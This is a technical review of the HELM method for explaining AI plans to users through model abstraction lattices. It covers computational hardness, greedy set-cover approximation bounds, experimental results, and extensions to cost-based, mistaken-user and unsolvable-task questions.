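Sreedharan and colleagues had already stated the union property in their 2018 conference paper, where a plan skips any action that can't go ahead. That rule makes every effect conditional on the action's preconditions, so the property can fail even when the panel fluent is an ordinary precondition. If the rover puts back only the panel fluent, the charging step does nothing and the plan goes on to sample the rock, which appears to need no charge. The four cases have the same results as in the table.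 The property holds under the 2021 rule, where the plan fails if an action can't go ahead.

Preconditions must also be simple lists of requirements that the program can check one at a time, as in the 2021 article. If sampling required either a charged battery or a cable to the lander, the rover might have to explain both alternatives before the foil failed.

Another premise is that a fluent is equally hard to explain to every listener. When two fluents block a foil, an engineer might find the one about solar panels easier to understand, while an operator might find the one about the battery easier. Either explanation would work for both people, but neither would be the easier one for both.

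Finally, the foil has to work in the user's own model, and that model has to be in the lattice. Suppose a user's model includes the 75% requirement, but they forget to include the charging step in their foil. The foil fails in their own model, so by the formal definition they need no explanation. HELM would assume the foil works in their model and tell them about the battery, when they only needed to notice the missing step.

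## How hard is it to find the cheapest explanation?

The cheapest explanation for a single foil is easy to find because it is the cheapest fluent that blocks the foil. With several foils, the program has to choose a combination of fluents, and each additional fluent that the user might lack doubles the number of combinations.

### What an explanation costs

Sreedharan and colleagues define explanation cost as the number of changes an explanation makes to the user's model. A change is a single statement about a fluent, such as its starting value or its role as a precondition of one action. The rover's message about "battery above 75%" makes five changes: one starting value, two preconditions and two effects. The message about the solar panels makes two, a starting value and a precondition.

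Each change concerns one fluent, so the cost of a set of fluents *E* is the sum of the costs of its members:

C(*E*) = Σ C(*p*), summed over every fluent *p* in *E*.

The cheapest explanation doesn't always have the fewest fluents. Suppose one fluent resolves two foils but takes twelve changes to describe, while two other fluents each resolve one of those foils and take two changes apiece. The pair takes four changes in total, so the program selects it over the single fluent. Sreedharan and colleagues justify this measure by arguing that a fluent appearing in every action may be harder to communicate than one appearing in a single action.

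### Choosing fluents is a set-cover problem

In the weighted set-cover problem, each set contains some items and has a weight, and the task is to select the sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every item. In HELM, the items are the foils. Each fluent corresponds to the set of foils it resolves, and the weight of that set is the cost of describing the fluent. The match is exact because, by the union property, a combination of fluents resolves only the foils that its members resolve individually.

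Sreedharan and colleagues also prove that choosing fluents is, in general, as hard as set cover. They show that deciding whether there is an explanation with at most *k* fluents is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed explanation quickly by putting the fluents back and running each foil. But a method that always found an answer quickly could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

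The proof turns an arbitrary set-cover problem into an explanation problem, with a foil for each item and a fluent for each set. It assumes a planning model in which putting back a fluent resolves exactly the foils in the corresponding set. The published sketch doesn't construct this model, but a simple one will do:

- Each set has a fluent that is false at the start and that no action can make true.
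- Each item has an action that achieves the goal. Its preconditions are the fluents of all the sets that contain the item.
- One further action achieves the goal and has no preconditions. This is the system's own plan.

Each foil consists of one item's action. In the coarsest model, which lacks all the set fluents, these actions have no preconditions, so every foil works. Putting back a fluent blocks exactly the foils whose items are in its set. An explanation with *k* fluents is therefore a cover with *k* sets, and vice versa.

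Finding the lowest explanation cost is just as hard, even though the theorem is about the number of fluents and cost is measured in changes. This is because we can add unused actions that require a particular fluent until every fluent takes the same number of changes to describe. The cheapest explanation is then the one with the fewest fluents.

The 2021 version of the theorem adds the condition that the program generates models as it needs them instead of receiving the full lattice as input. Without this condition, the result would probably fail, because computer scientists measure running time against the size of the input. A full lattice over *n* fluents has 2ⁿ models, so if the input listed them all, even trying every combination of fluents would count as fast.

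In practice, the difficulty depends on the number of foils. Four foils need at most four fluents, so with 12 predicates to choose from, a program must consider at most 12 + 66 + 220 + 495 = 793 combinations. Few people questioning a plan will have dozens of alternatives in mind. The number of foils could become large if the system also used those from earlier conversations, which Sreedharan and colleagues mention as a possible source of information about the user.

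The original form of model reconciliation is harder still. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) places the search for a minimal explanation in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP. Solving a problem in this class means deciding whether some choice holds up against every possible challenge. Here the choice is an explanation, and the challenges are all the cheaper plans that the user might still think of. HELM avoids this extra level of difficulty because the program only has to check the foils that the user names.

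Search methods for model reconciliation have also developed slowly. According to Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, most still use blind breadth-first search, and the available heuristics are "rudimentary at best". One of their proposals is to translate the task into a two-agent planning problem, in which a leader picks an explanation and a follower checks whether it is valid.

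### Three ways to search

Sreedharan and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the fluents: a blind search, a greedy algorithm and a heuristic search.

The blind search always finds the cheapest explanation because it tests candidates in order of cost. It starts with an empty explanation. At each step, it takes the cheapest candidate from its list, puts that candidate's fluents back into the coarsest models and checks the foils. If all the foils fail, the search stops. Otherwise, it adds to the list every candidate it can make by including one more fluent.

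In their 2018 conference paper, Sreedharan and colleagues observe that putting a fluent back into each model in the minimal abstracting set gives the minimal abstracting set of the updated lattice. The program can therefore keep only those few models and update them at each step, without returning to the lattice.

The greedy algorithm commits to one fluent at a time and never reconsiders:

1. Find the coarsest models in which all the foils work.
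2. Find each fluent's resolution set by putting the fluent back on its own and running the foils.
3. Divide each fluent's cost by the number of unresolved foils it would resolve, and choose the fluent with the lowest result.
4. Cross off the foils that this fluent resolves. If any remain, go back to step 3.

The heuristic search works like the blind search, but it orders candidates by their cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come, a standard method known as A*. The estimate comes from a simplified run of the greedy algorithm. This version counts a foil as resolved if the fluent is a precondition of any action in it, so it doesn't have to run the foils to find each resolution set.

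This shortcut can count too many foils. "Battery above 75%" is a precondition of sampling, so the shortcut counts the engineer's foil as resolved, although the charging step would make the condition true in time. Sreedharan and colleagues expect the shortcut to include every foil that the fluent really resolves, but it misses any foil that fails only because the fluent is part of the goal. The estimate can also exceed the true remaining cost, so the heuristic search may stop at an explanation that isn't the cheapest.

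### How far the greedy answer can be from the cheapest

A small invented example shows how the greedy algorithm can go wrong. There are six foils and three fluents, each with a cost of 1.

| Fluent | Foils it resolves | Cost per foil at the start | Cost per foil after choosing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1/4 | – |

The algorithm chooses C first because it has the lowest cost per foil. This leaves foils 1 and 6, so it has to add both A and B, for a total cost of 3. A and B without C would have resolved every foil at a cost of 2, which is the minimum because only A resolves foil 1 and only B resolves foil 6.

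Once the explanation includes A and B, fluent C is redundant, but the algorithm has no step for removing it, so the user hears about C unnecessarily. A final check for redundant fluents would correct the answer here, though it wouldn't always produce the cheapest explanation.

The example also contradicts a published guarantee. In both 2018 papers and the 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues state that the greedy explanation costs at most ln *k* times as much as the cheapest one, where *k* is the largest number of foils that any single fluent resolves. Here *k* is 4 and the cheapest explanation costs 2, so the greedy explanation should cost at most 2 × ln 4 ≈ 2.77, but it costs 3. The example meets the theorem's assumptions because the planning model from the hardness proof can reproduce it exactly, with added actions to make the costs equal.

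The formula fails even more clearly for fewer foils. With one foil, *k* is 1 and ln 1 is 0, so the explanation would have to cost nothing. If *k* is 2, the limit is about 0.69 times the lowest possible cost, and no explanation can cost that little. The stated guarantee is therefore false for every test in the papers' experiments that used one or two foils.

The papers cite Young (2008), in *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms*, for the guarantee, but Young proves a different limit. The greedy cost is at most H(*k*) times the lowest cost, where H(*k*) is the harmonic number

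H(*k*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*.

For the six foils, H(4) is about 2.08, so the greedy explanation can cost at most 4.17, and it actually costs 3. Young remarks that H(*k*) is approximately ln *k*, which may be where the mistaken version came from. The approximation is reasonable for large *k*, but it is too low to serve as a guarantee. The lecture note *Greedy Set Cover* gives a safe upper bound on H(*k*) of 1 + ln *k*, which allows a cost of up to 4.77 when *k* = 4.

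Young's proof is short. Whenever the greedy algorithm chooses a fluent, divide the fluent's cost equally among the foils it newly resolves. The shares add up to the total greedy cost. Now take any fluent *p* in the cheapest explanation. When *i* of its foils are still unresolved, the algorithm could choose *p* at a price of C(*p*)/*i* per foil. It always takes the lowest price, so the next of these foils to be resolved has a share of at most C(*p*)/*i*. The shares of all the foils that *p* resolves therefore come to at most

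C(*p*) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) = C(*p*) × H(*k*).

Every foil belongs to at least one fluent in the cheapest explanation, so adding up these limits for all the fluents in that explanation shows that the greedy cost is at most H(*k*) times the lowest cost.

In the example, foils 2, 3, 4 and 5 each have a share of 1/4, from fluent C. Foils 1 and 6 each have a share of 1, so the shares total 3. The shares of fluent A's foils add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.5, which is below the limit of H(3) ≈ 1.83.

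The corrected limit grows slowly, to about 2.9 when one fluent resolves ten foils and 5.2 when it resolves a hundred. Young reports that, under likely assumptions about complexity, no fast method can have a substantially better guarantee than ln *n* for *n* items in general. But if at most *r* fluents block each foil, another simple method finds an explanation whose cost is at most *r* times the minimum, however many foils there are. When only one or two fluents block each foil, this guarantee could be stronger than the greedy method's.

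The harmonic limit also depends on the union property. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use the greedy method when foils would work but cost more than the system's plan.

### The 2018 experiments

The 2021 article reprints its benchmark results from experiments that Sreedharan and colleagues ran in 2018 to compare the three methods. The five tasks, all from the International Planning Competition, are the rover task, Sokoban, Barman (mixing drinks), Satellite (scheduling observations) and Woodworking. For each of the 30 problems in a task, the researchers randomly chose half the predicates as ones that a user might lack and ran each method with one, two and four foils.

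The table shows the average results for four foils. "Describe everything" is the cost of explaining every predicate that the user might lack.

| Task | Predicates | Describe everything | Blind search: cost | Blind search: time | Greedy: cost | Greedy: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 7 | 90.70 | 17.19 | 24.99 s | 18.45 | 10.34 s |
| Rover | 12 | 192.83 | 10.87 | 203.83 s | 11.42 | 49.32 s |
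| Satellite | 4 | 62.73 | 43.27 | 18.67 s | 43.88 | 5.85 s |
| Woodworking | 7 | 154.00 | 28.62 | 24.70 s | 30.41 | 12.13 s |
| Sokoban | 3 | 220.69 | 136.41 | 8.75 s | 141.93 | 5.23 s |

The greedy explanations cost between 1.4% and 7.3% more than the cheapest ones on average, far less than the harmonic limit allows. The greedy algorithm also took between 40% and 76% less time. In the rover task, it cut the wait from nearly three and a half minutes to 49 seconds but made about half an extra change to the user's model.

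How much detail the cheapest explanation spares the user depends heavily on the task. In the rover task, the cheapest explanation for four foils took about 6% of the changes needed to describe everything. In Satellite, it took 69%, because there were only four predicates to choose from and the explanation used 2.29 of them on average. Sokoban explanations are probably long because the starting state describes the puzzle's layout in many separate facts, each of which counts as a change. A person could take in the same information from a map at a glance, so the number of changes may overstate the effort of understanding the explanation.

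With one foil, the greedy algorithm has no advantage in principle, since every method can find the cheapest blocking fluent. The average explanation cost was the same for all three methods. In the rover task, however, the greedy algorithm took 19.18 seconds, compared with 7.86 for the blind search and 5.22 for the heuristic search. It works out the resolution set of every predicate before choosing any, which Sreedharan and colleagues say can be slow when plans are long. The blind search can stop as soon as it finds one predicate that makes the foil fail. The greedy algorithm's extra preparation saves time when there are more foils, and with four foils it was the fastest method in all five tasks.

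The heuristic search was faster than the blind search in every comparison, but often not by much. With four foils in the rover task, it took about 11% less time. Its average costs matched those of the blind search except in the rover task with two foils, where its published average is slightly lower (6.12 against 6.13). No cost can be lower than the true optimum, so the difference is presumably a rounding error or a mistake in the table.

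These results are good evidence for computing the resolution sets in advance, but weaker evidence for accepting an explanation that isn't the cheapest. Once the program knows the resolution sets, it can find the cheapest explanation for a small number of foils almost immediately. Four foils have only 16 subsets. Starting from the empty subset, the program can record the cheapest way to resolve each one by trying each of the 12 predicates in turn, which takes 192 simple steps. The experiments compared the greedy algorithm with a blind search that checks the foils again for each candidate, so they don't separate the benefit of computing the sets in advance from the benefit of choosing greedily.

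The conference paper states that the experiments used plain deletion, but there is also some doubt about this. In their February 2018 version, Sreedharan and colleagues report the same costs and running times to the last decimal, but describe models with non-deterministic effects. The identical running times suggest that both papers report the same runs, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

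A more serious limitation is that Sreedharan and colleagues generated the foils instead of collecting them from people. They picked random models from the lattice and used them to produce plans that fail in the detailed model, so every foil was certain to work in at least one model in the lattice. Because the experiments relied on the same account of the user as HELM, they couldn't measure how often a real person's suggestion would work in none of the models.

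The choice of predicates was also random, whereas a designer would list things that users are likely to overlook. A random half of the rover task's predicates might include facts that everyone knows. A planning program will also use any missing precondition to shorten its plan, so its foils may fail for more reasons, or different ones, than the alternatives people suggest. The running times give a reasonable idea of how the methods compare on problems of this size, but the costs are a weaker guide to how long explanations would be for real users.

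## What if the question is about cost, the user is mistaken, or some concepts are harder than others?

So far, we have assumed that the user's foil is a plan that fails in the rover's model, that the user lacks some facts but believes nothing false, and that a statement about one fluent is as easy to understand as a statement about any other. Sreedharan and colleagues relax all three assumptions in their 2021 article.

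### Foils that work but cost more

In an invented example, a rover has to send its lander a rock reading from location w1 and a soil reading from w2. Every drive uses 3 units of energy. Every transmission uses 1 unit, or 5 more if the rover is on hilly ground. Both w1 and w2 are hilly. The rover plans to take both readings, drive on to flat ground at w3 and transmit from there, using 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11 units in total. The user asks why it doesn't transmit each reading where it was taken, which would save the drive to w3.

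This foil works in every model, including the rover's own, so no fluent blocks it. The user has overlooked its cost, which is 2 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 18.

The cost of transmitting is state-dependent, which means that the same action can cost different amounts in different states. Sreedharan and colleagues give each action a list of pairs (φ, *c*), where φ is a condition and *c* is a cost of zero or more. Carrying out action *a* in state *s* then costs

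cost(*a*, *s*) = Σ *c*, summed over the pairs whose condition φ holds in *s*.

The pairs for transmitting from w1 are (always, 1) and (w1 is hilly, 5). A plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its actions in the states where the rover performs them.

Projection merges states, and an action may cost different amounts in the merged states. The coarser model uses the lowest amount. For example, removing "w1 is hilly" merges a state in which transmitting costs 6 with one in which it costs 1, so transmitting costs 1 in the coarser model. To a user who doesn't know that w1 and w2 are hilly, the foil therefore seems to cost only 8. This rule comes from research on planning programs. *Abstractions for Planning with State-Dependent Action Costs* (Geißer, Keller and Mattmüller) uses it to produce estimates that never exceed the true cost of reaching the goal.

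Before the user objects, the rover announces its plan and the plan's cost in the rover's own model, C_R, which is 11 here. A set of fluents now counts as explanatory if, once the rover restores them, every foil either fails or costs more than C_R.

The lattice argument survives because adding detail can never make a plan look cheaper. Putting a fluent back splits each merged state into smaller groups of detailed states. At each step, the foil passes through one of these groups, and the lowest cost in part of a group can't be below the lowest cost in the whole. So if model *M*′ is at least as detailed as *M*, then for any plan π

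cost(π, *M*′) ≥ cost(π, *M*).

If an explanation pushes the foil's cost above 11 in the coarsest model, the foil also costs more than 11 in the user's updated model. Sreedharan and colleagues link this result to costs never being negative, but it follows from the minimum rule alone. The comparison uses the plan's true cost and may understate the foil's, so the rover never dismisses a foil that is really cheaper.

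The minimum rule probably describes people less well than the rule for preconditions does. Someone who has never heard of a requirement will plan as if it didn't exist, but someone who doesn't know how heavy a block is has no reason to assume that it is light. The minimum can also be far below the true cost. In one example from Geißer and colleagues, removing *n* fluents leaves a model in which an action costs 1, although its cost in the starting state is 2ⁿ. A person would probably guess something in between. The explanation still works for them, since their estimate of the foil's cost is at least the minimum, but it may tell them more than they need.

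No explanation exists if the foil costs no more than the plan, because the user has found an alternative at least as good and the rover has nothing to correct. This can happen when a planning program returns a good plan without searching for the best one.

### When one fluent is not enough

The table shows the foil's apparent cost as the rover puts fluents back, with the surcharge of 5 and then with a surcharge of 2. The plan costs 11 in both cases because it avoids transmitting from hilly ground.

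| Fluents put back | Foil's cost, surcharge of 5 | Foil's cost, surcharge of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| w1 is hilly | 13 | 10 |
| w2 is hilly | 13 | 10 |
| Both | 18 | 12 |

With the larger surcharge, explaining either fluent is enough to resolve the foil. With the smaller one, the foil still looks cheaper than the plan after the rover explains one hill, and its cost rises above 11 only when the rover explains both. Each fluent's resolution set is therefore empty, but the pair resolves the foil, so the union property fails.

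Without that property, the set-cover bound no longer holds for the greedy algorithm. Here the algorithm can't choose a first fluent, because neither fluent resolves the foil alone. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore go back to searching through combinations of fluents.

The guarantee that the shortest explanation is the same for every user also fails, though the paper doesn't discuss this. A user who already knows that w1 is hilly thinks the foil costs 10 and needs to hear only about w2. The rover can't tell this user from one who doesn't know about either hill, so it explains both.

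### The test with costlier foils

Standard planning tasks don't have costs of this kind, so Sreedharan and colleagues added them to four tasks and generated five problems for each.

| Task | What makes an action expensive | Average explanation size | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | stacking a block on an unsteady one | 4.4 | 8.3 s |
| Gripper (carrying balls between rooms) | picking up a heavy ball, or a second ball with a full gripper | 5.4 | 7.4 s |
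| Rover | transmitting from a hilly location | 4.0 | 9.7 s |
| Zenotravel (flying passengers between cities) | flying between distant cities | 6.6 | 8.9 s |

Some of the problems were fairly large, with up to 20 blocks in BlocksWorld and 20 to 60 passengers in Zenotravel. The run times suggest that the search is practical at this scale even without the greedy algorithm.

The sizes are harder to interpret. Elsewhere in the 2021 article, "size" means the number of predicates in an explanation. But the article also reports that the predicate "unsteady" alone was enough to explain the foils in a BlocksWorld example, which fits poorly with an average of 4.4 predicates. The figures may instead count changes to the user's model. The results also don't include a size for an explanation of everything the user might lack, so they don't show how much detail the method leaves out.

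The researchers generated some foils with Metric-FF, a planning program that looks for a working plan but not necessarily the lowest-cost one, and wrote others by hand using their knowledge of the tasks. They don't report how many they wrote by hand. Since they had also chosen which costs to add, they knew which costs a foil had to fail to account for. The test shows that the explanation program can find an explanation when one of these added costs is the reason, but it provides little evidence about the alternatives that users would suggest.

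### Other ways to explain a difference in cost

Geißer and colleagues had found the same kind of mistake in a planning program. Counterexample-guided refinement normally adds detail to the coarse model when its plan fails in the detailed one. Their version also adds detail when the plan works in both models but costs more in the detailed one, a case they call a "cost mismatch flaw". In their example, the coarse model's best plan is a single action that seems to cost 1 but really costs 3, while a two-step plan would cost 2.

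HELM adds detail to the user's model until the foil's cost looks too high. Krarup, Coles and colleagues remove detail instead in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*. Their program compares the original plan with the best one it can find that satisfies the user's constraint. It then relaxes the task until the two plans are equally good, and the part it had to remove is the explanation.

In their example, a driver has to deliver meat and cereals. The faster route takes 25 minutes and ends with the meat, which spoils after 22 minutes unless the truck is refrigerated. If the user insists on the unrefrigerated truck, the driver has to take the other route, which takes 35 minutes. If meat never spoiled, either truck could finish in 25 minutes, so the program would give spoilage as the reason. The program doesn't need any information about what the user knows, but it can't adapt its answer to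 that knowledge either.

Some evidence suggests that people explain differences in cost in a similar way. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues gave 20 people four planning tasks and asked them why certain constraints made the plan worse or the task impossible. For each answer, they removed the cited feature from the formal model and checked whether the difference disappeared. They conclude that people use abstractions in their explanations. This supports naming the fact responsible for a difference, though the participants gave explanations rather than received them. They also point out that nobody has directly compared the existing abstraction-based methods, so we don't know whether users would prefer HELM's answers about cost or those from Krarup and colleagues' method.

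### Users with false beliefs

An observer might believe something false, such as that the rover can reset anywhere, rather than lack a fact, such as that the rover has a battery. That observer might suggest that the rover drive to w1, reset there and then sample the rock. A reset requires the rover to be at the lander, but "rover at the lander" isn't on the designer's list of fluents that a user might lack. The foil therefore fails in every model, and HELM has no model to start from.

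To allow for a mistaken user, Sreedharan and colleagues treat the user's model as a projection of some unknown, faulty version of the rover's model. The faulty version has the same fluents but may be wrong about the actions, the starting state or the goal. The program can no longer infer from a foil which fluents the user lacks, because false beliefs, like ignorance, can make a bad plan look workable. It therefore looks only for the level of detail at which the foil fails, without trying to locate the user in the lattice.

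The user could be wrong about any fluent, so the lattice must let the program remove every fluent in the rover's model. The model at the top of the lattice then has no fluents. Its goal is empty and every action is possible, so every foil works. The search then proceeds as before and finds that explaining "rover at the lander" is enough for the observer's foil.

To see why this answer works for a user whose model the rover has never seen, let *E* be the set of fluents the rover explains, and let *N* be the projection of the rover's model that keeps only those fluents.

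1. The program chose *E* so that the foil fails in *N*.
2. The explanation corrects everything the user believes about the fluents in *E*. Deleting all the other fluents from the user's corrected model therefore also gives *N*.
3. Projection never removes a working plan, so if the foil worked in the user's corrected model, it would also work in *N*.
4. It doesn't work in *N*, so it fails in the user's corrected model too, whatever else the user still gets wrong.

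The second step assumes that the user gives up false beliefs about these fluents as well as accepting true ones. Suppose a user thinks that driving in sunlight charges the battery above 75%. The rover tells them that the battery is low, that sampling needs a higher charge and that a reset provides it. They could accept all of this and still expect the drive to w1 to charge the battery. The rover doesn't know about this belief, so it can't deny it directly. It has to add that it has listed everything that affects the charge.

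The explanation may contain a lot that the user already knows. If the rover can drive in both directions between w0, w1 and the lander, describing "rover at the lander" takes eight statements:

- one for the starting value;
- two for the drives that end at the lander, which make the fluent true;
- four for the drives that leave the lander, which require the fluent and then make it false;
- one for the reset, which requires it.

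The observer needed only the last of these. Model reconciliation would make that single correction, but only if the system already had the observer's model.

Errors about other fluents remain, and they can affect the user's view of the rover's own plan. Suppose the user also thinks, wrongly, that the drive to the lander needs the battery above 75%. After the explanation, they know that their suggestion fails, but they think the rover's plan fails too, because they believe the battery is too low for its first step. This can't happen in basic HELM, where the rover's plan always still seems valid to the user after the explanation.

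Sreedharan and colleagues present this extension as a way to avoid having to know or learn the user's model, a requirement they call one of the most restrictive assumptions in model reconciliation. The argument supports their claim for the limited purpose of refuting foils, provided that every fluent in the user's model is also in the rover's.

They didn't test the extension separately, because it reduces to a search they had already tested. That is a good reason to expect correct answers from the program, but the search is now larger. In the earlier experiments, a user could lack only half of a task's predicates. If a user could be wrong about all 24 or so predicates in the rover task, four foils would mean up to 24 + 276 + 2,024 + 10,626 = 12,950 combinations instead of 793. The experiments also don't measure how much of a typical explanation a mistaken user would already know.

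### Concepts of unequal difficulty

Explanation cost is measured by the number of statements, so a statement about where the sugar belongs counts the same as one about how a robot's arm can move. This is unrealistic for a robot that puts away groceries. Most people can follow the rule that medicines go in the medicine cabinet, but understanding the limits on how the robot can grasp and reach things takes some knowledge of robotics.

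A designer may also be able to describe the same limit at several levels of detail. *Plan Explanation Through Search in an Abstract Model Space* uses several models in its grocery demonstration. The most detailed model specifies the exact position of the robot's hand and the path of its arm. A coarser model specifies only whether the robot grasps the bottom, middle or top of the object. A still coarser one has a single predicate for whether a place is reachable.

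Suppose a user suggests that the robot grasp a sugar jar near its bottom and put it in the medicine cabinet. This fails because the cabinet is only for medicines and because the low grasp would make the arm hit the table. If the storage rule takes three statements to explain and the grasp problem takes two, basic HELM explains the grasp problem, although most users would find the storage rule easier to understand.

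Sreedharan and colleagues let the designer prevent this by leaving models out of the lattice. In this example, the designer includes only three models: the robot's own, one that lacks the grasp fluent, and one that lacks both the grasp and storage fluents. From the coarsest model, the program can restore the storage fluent but not the grasp fluent alone, so the easy concept comes first.

Searching this lattice directly causes a different problem, because the program may explain more than it needs to. If the user suggests the same grasp but the correct shelf, only the grasp blocks the foil, but the program still has to put back the storage fluent on its way down and may then explain both. When there are several foils, it is hard to work out afterwards which fluents were necessary. The greedy algorithm and the heuristic search also stop working.

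The solution is to search a larger lattice, called a completion, while keeping the designer's order in the costs. The completion contains all the designer's models and edges, plus whatever else is needed to make it proposition-conserving, so that the program can put back any missing fluent directly. In the grocery example, the only new model is the one that lacks just the storage fluent. The program can create such models during the search, so the designer doesn't have to supply them.

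Each fluent *p* then has an adjusted cost:

C_L(*p*) = C(*p*) + max L(*p*, *M*), taken over the models *M* in the minimal abstracting set.

The penalty L(*p*, *M*) is proportional to the cost of the lowest-cost set of fluents that includes *p* and leads from *M* to another of the designer's models. For the storage fluent, that set contains only the storage fluent. For the grasp fluent, it contains both fluents, because the designer's lattice has no model that includes the grasp fluent without the storage fluent. With a constant of proportionality of 1, the costs are as follows.

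| Fluent | Original cost | Penalty | Adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage rule | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Grasp | 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 7 |

The program now explains the storage rule when both fluents block the foil. When only the grasp blocks it, the program explains the grasp instead. Every fluent again has a fixed cost in a proposition-conserving lattice, so the greedy algorithm and the heuristic search work as before, though looking up the penalties takes extra time.

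Sreedharan and colleagues say the penalty ensures that the program considers a concept only after those at higher levels of the designer's lattice, but that depends on the constant, which they don't specify. If the storage rule took five statements instead of three, its adjusted cost would be 5 + 5 = 10 and the grasp's would be 2 + 7 = 9, so the grasp would again come first. The storage rule would come first only if the constant were greater than 1.5.

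The designer has to supply the order before the robot meets any users, and must specify the whole lattice, not just its most detailed and coarsest models. By leaving a model out, the designer assumes that no user has that combination of knowledge, which can easily be wrong. A robotics engineer visiting the house may know all about grasping but not where the family keeps its sugar. The three-model lattice has no model that matches what this engineer knows, but the completion does, so the explanation will still work for them.

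However, the penalties reflect what the designer considers difficult, and the user's foil doesn't change them. If an engineer overlooked both obstacles to putting the jar in the cabinet, the robot would explain the storage rule, even if the engineer would have found the collision easier to understand.

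## What if the user names no complete alternative, or the outcome depends on chance?

In its basic form, HELM needs a complete plan as its foil, and many questions don't include one. A user might ask why the rover can't do a task at all, or mention only one step of an alternative. When actions sometimes fail, a fixed sequence of actions also doesn't describe an alternative well.

### Tasks with no solution

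*Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) describes a taxi service that turns down a request to pick up a user and three friends, and suggests two taxis instead. A new city rule limits each taxi to two passengers. A single taxi picking up all four people would at some point have to hold three, which the rule forbids. Pointing out this impossible subgoal explains the refusal to the user, and the paper's method looks for such subgoals.

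Earlier programs could prove that a task has no solution, but they produced proofs for other programs to check. The 2019 method aims at an answer for people, in three steps:

1. Find the cheapest set of fluents that makes the task unsolvable in the coarsest models.
2. List the subgoals that any solution would have to reach.
3. Report the first subgoal on the list that the system can't reach.

Without a complete alternative to test, the program infers from the question that the user thinks the task has a solution. It therefore discards the models in which the task is unsolvable and starts from the least detailed of the rest. The explanation also works in the user's own model, because a more detailed version of an unsolvable model is unsolvable too.

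When the user names no complete alternative, explaining is harder than answering one foil because the explanation has to rule out every plan that works in the coarse model. Suppose two roads lead to a rock. One crosses ground too rough for the rover, and the other takes more charge than its battery can hold. Explaining only one of these facts leaves the other road looking usable, so the explanation has to include both. Testing each candidate explanation also means solving a planning problem to establish that no plan works, rather than just running a single foil.

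The optimal explanation can then depend on what the user already knows, as it can with costlier foils. Sreedharan and colleagues say the search can find the explanation that is optimal for the coarsest models, but this may tell a better-informed user too much.

For the second step, the program uses landmarks, which are conditions that every working plan must make true at some point. It takes them from a slightly coarser model in which the task still has a solution, because the model where the task is unsolvable has no working plans to examine. Projection preserves plans, so any plan in the more detailed model would have to satisfy the same landmarks.

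In the third step, the program tests each landmark together with those that must come before it, because a rover might have enough charge to reach either of two places but not one after the other. To do this, the program adds fluents that record which landmarks a plan has reached. If the rover can reach all the landmarks, the program reports the final goal as the unreachable one.

### Questions that name only part of a plan

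In the 2019 rover example, the rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample and return to its starting point, but it reports that this is impossible. An operator with a less detailed map asks why it doesn't collect the rock from point P4 and the soil from point P7. The operator names two actions but not their order or the route between them.

Sreedharan and colleagues treat a question that names no complete alternative as advice, a constraint that divides all plans into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The program builds this constraint into the planning model by adding fluents that record how much of the advice a plan has followed, and by extending the goal so that a plan must follow all of it. It then explains why the constrained task has no solution. Projection never deletes the added fluents, so coarser models keep every working plan that follows the advice.

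The rover's answer is that it can't reach P4 because it can drive only between points connected by passable ground. This rules out every order and route the operator might have had in mind. In basic HELM, the operator would have had to choose one complete plan, and could have suggested a slightly different one after hearing why it failed. A complete foil is the special case in which the advice allows exactly one plan.

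Answering a broader question may take a longer explanation, since it has to show that more plans fail. Someone must also translate the user's words into a formal constraint, a step Sreedharan and colleagues leave for later work. The method applies only when the user's advice is impossible to follow. If the rover could reach P4 with a less efficient plan, the constrained task would have a solution, so there would be no failure to explain.

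### Tests of the unsolvability method

Sreedharan and colleagues ran two surveys on the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk. Participants read a conversation in which Alice asks why Bob's delivery plan doesn't include something else, such as using an aeroplane, and chose among three explanations.

In the first survey, 39 people gave usable answers. They chose between an unreachable subgoal, the subgoal with one example of a failed plan, and a list of several failed plans. About 95% chose one of the first two, and 51% chose the subgoal alone. This is strong evidence that people prefer a short answer to a list of failures.

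The second survey replaced the list with a single failed plan and had 60 usable answers. About 75% chose an explanation that included the subgoal, and 44% wanted both the subgoal and the failed plan. But two of the three options included the subgoal, so random choices would average 67% and would produce a result at least this high about one time in ten. Both surveys measured which explanation people preferred and didn't test what they had understood.

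The researchers then timed the program on five problems in each of eight tasks. It explained all 40 problems within the 100-minute limit.

| Task | Predicates the user might lack | Explanation cost | Cost of describing everything | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4 | 11.6 | 30.2 | 8 s |
| Satellite | 8 | 6.0 | 43.6 | 19 s |
| Depots | 5 | 13.0 | 51.0 | 20 s |
| Rover | 8 | 7.5 | 15.75 | 264 s |
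| Storage | 7 | 20.0 | 55.8 | 50 s |
| Overconstrained Rover | 8 | 29.8 | 92.6 | 2,047 s |
| Overconstrained TPP | 8 | 842.8 | 881.2 | 1,066 s |
| Bottleneck | 3 | 60.8 | 66.2 | 504 s |

The first five tasks come from ordinary planning competitions. Sreedharan and colleagues made their problems unsolvable by forbidding a landmark, so each had a single deliberate cause. The last three come from a 2016 competition on unsolvable problems, and the method did less well on them. In two of the three, the explanation used more than 90% of the changes needed for a full description, and average times ranged from 8 to 34 minutes. The answer was fairly focused, though, in one overconstrained problem where a rover had too little energy for a goal with eight parts. The program explained two predicates about energy and identified two parts of the goal that the rover couldn't achieve.

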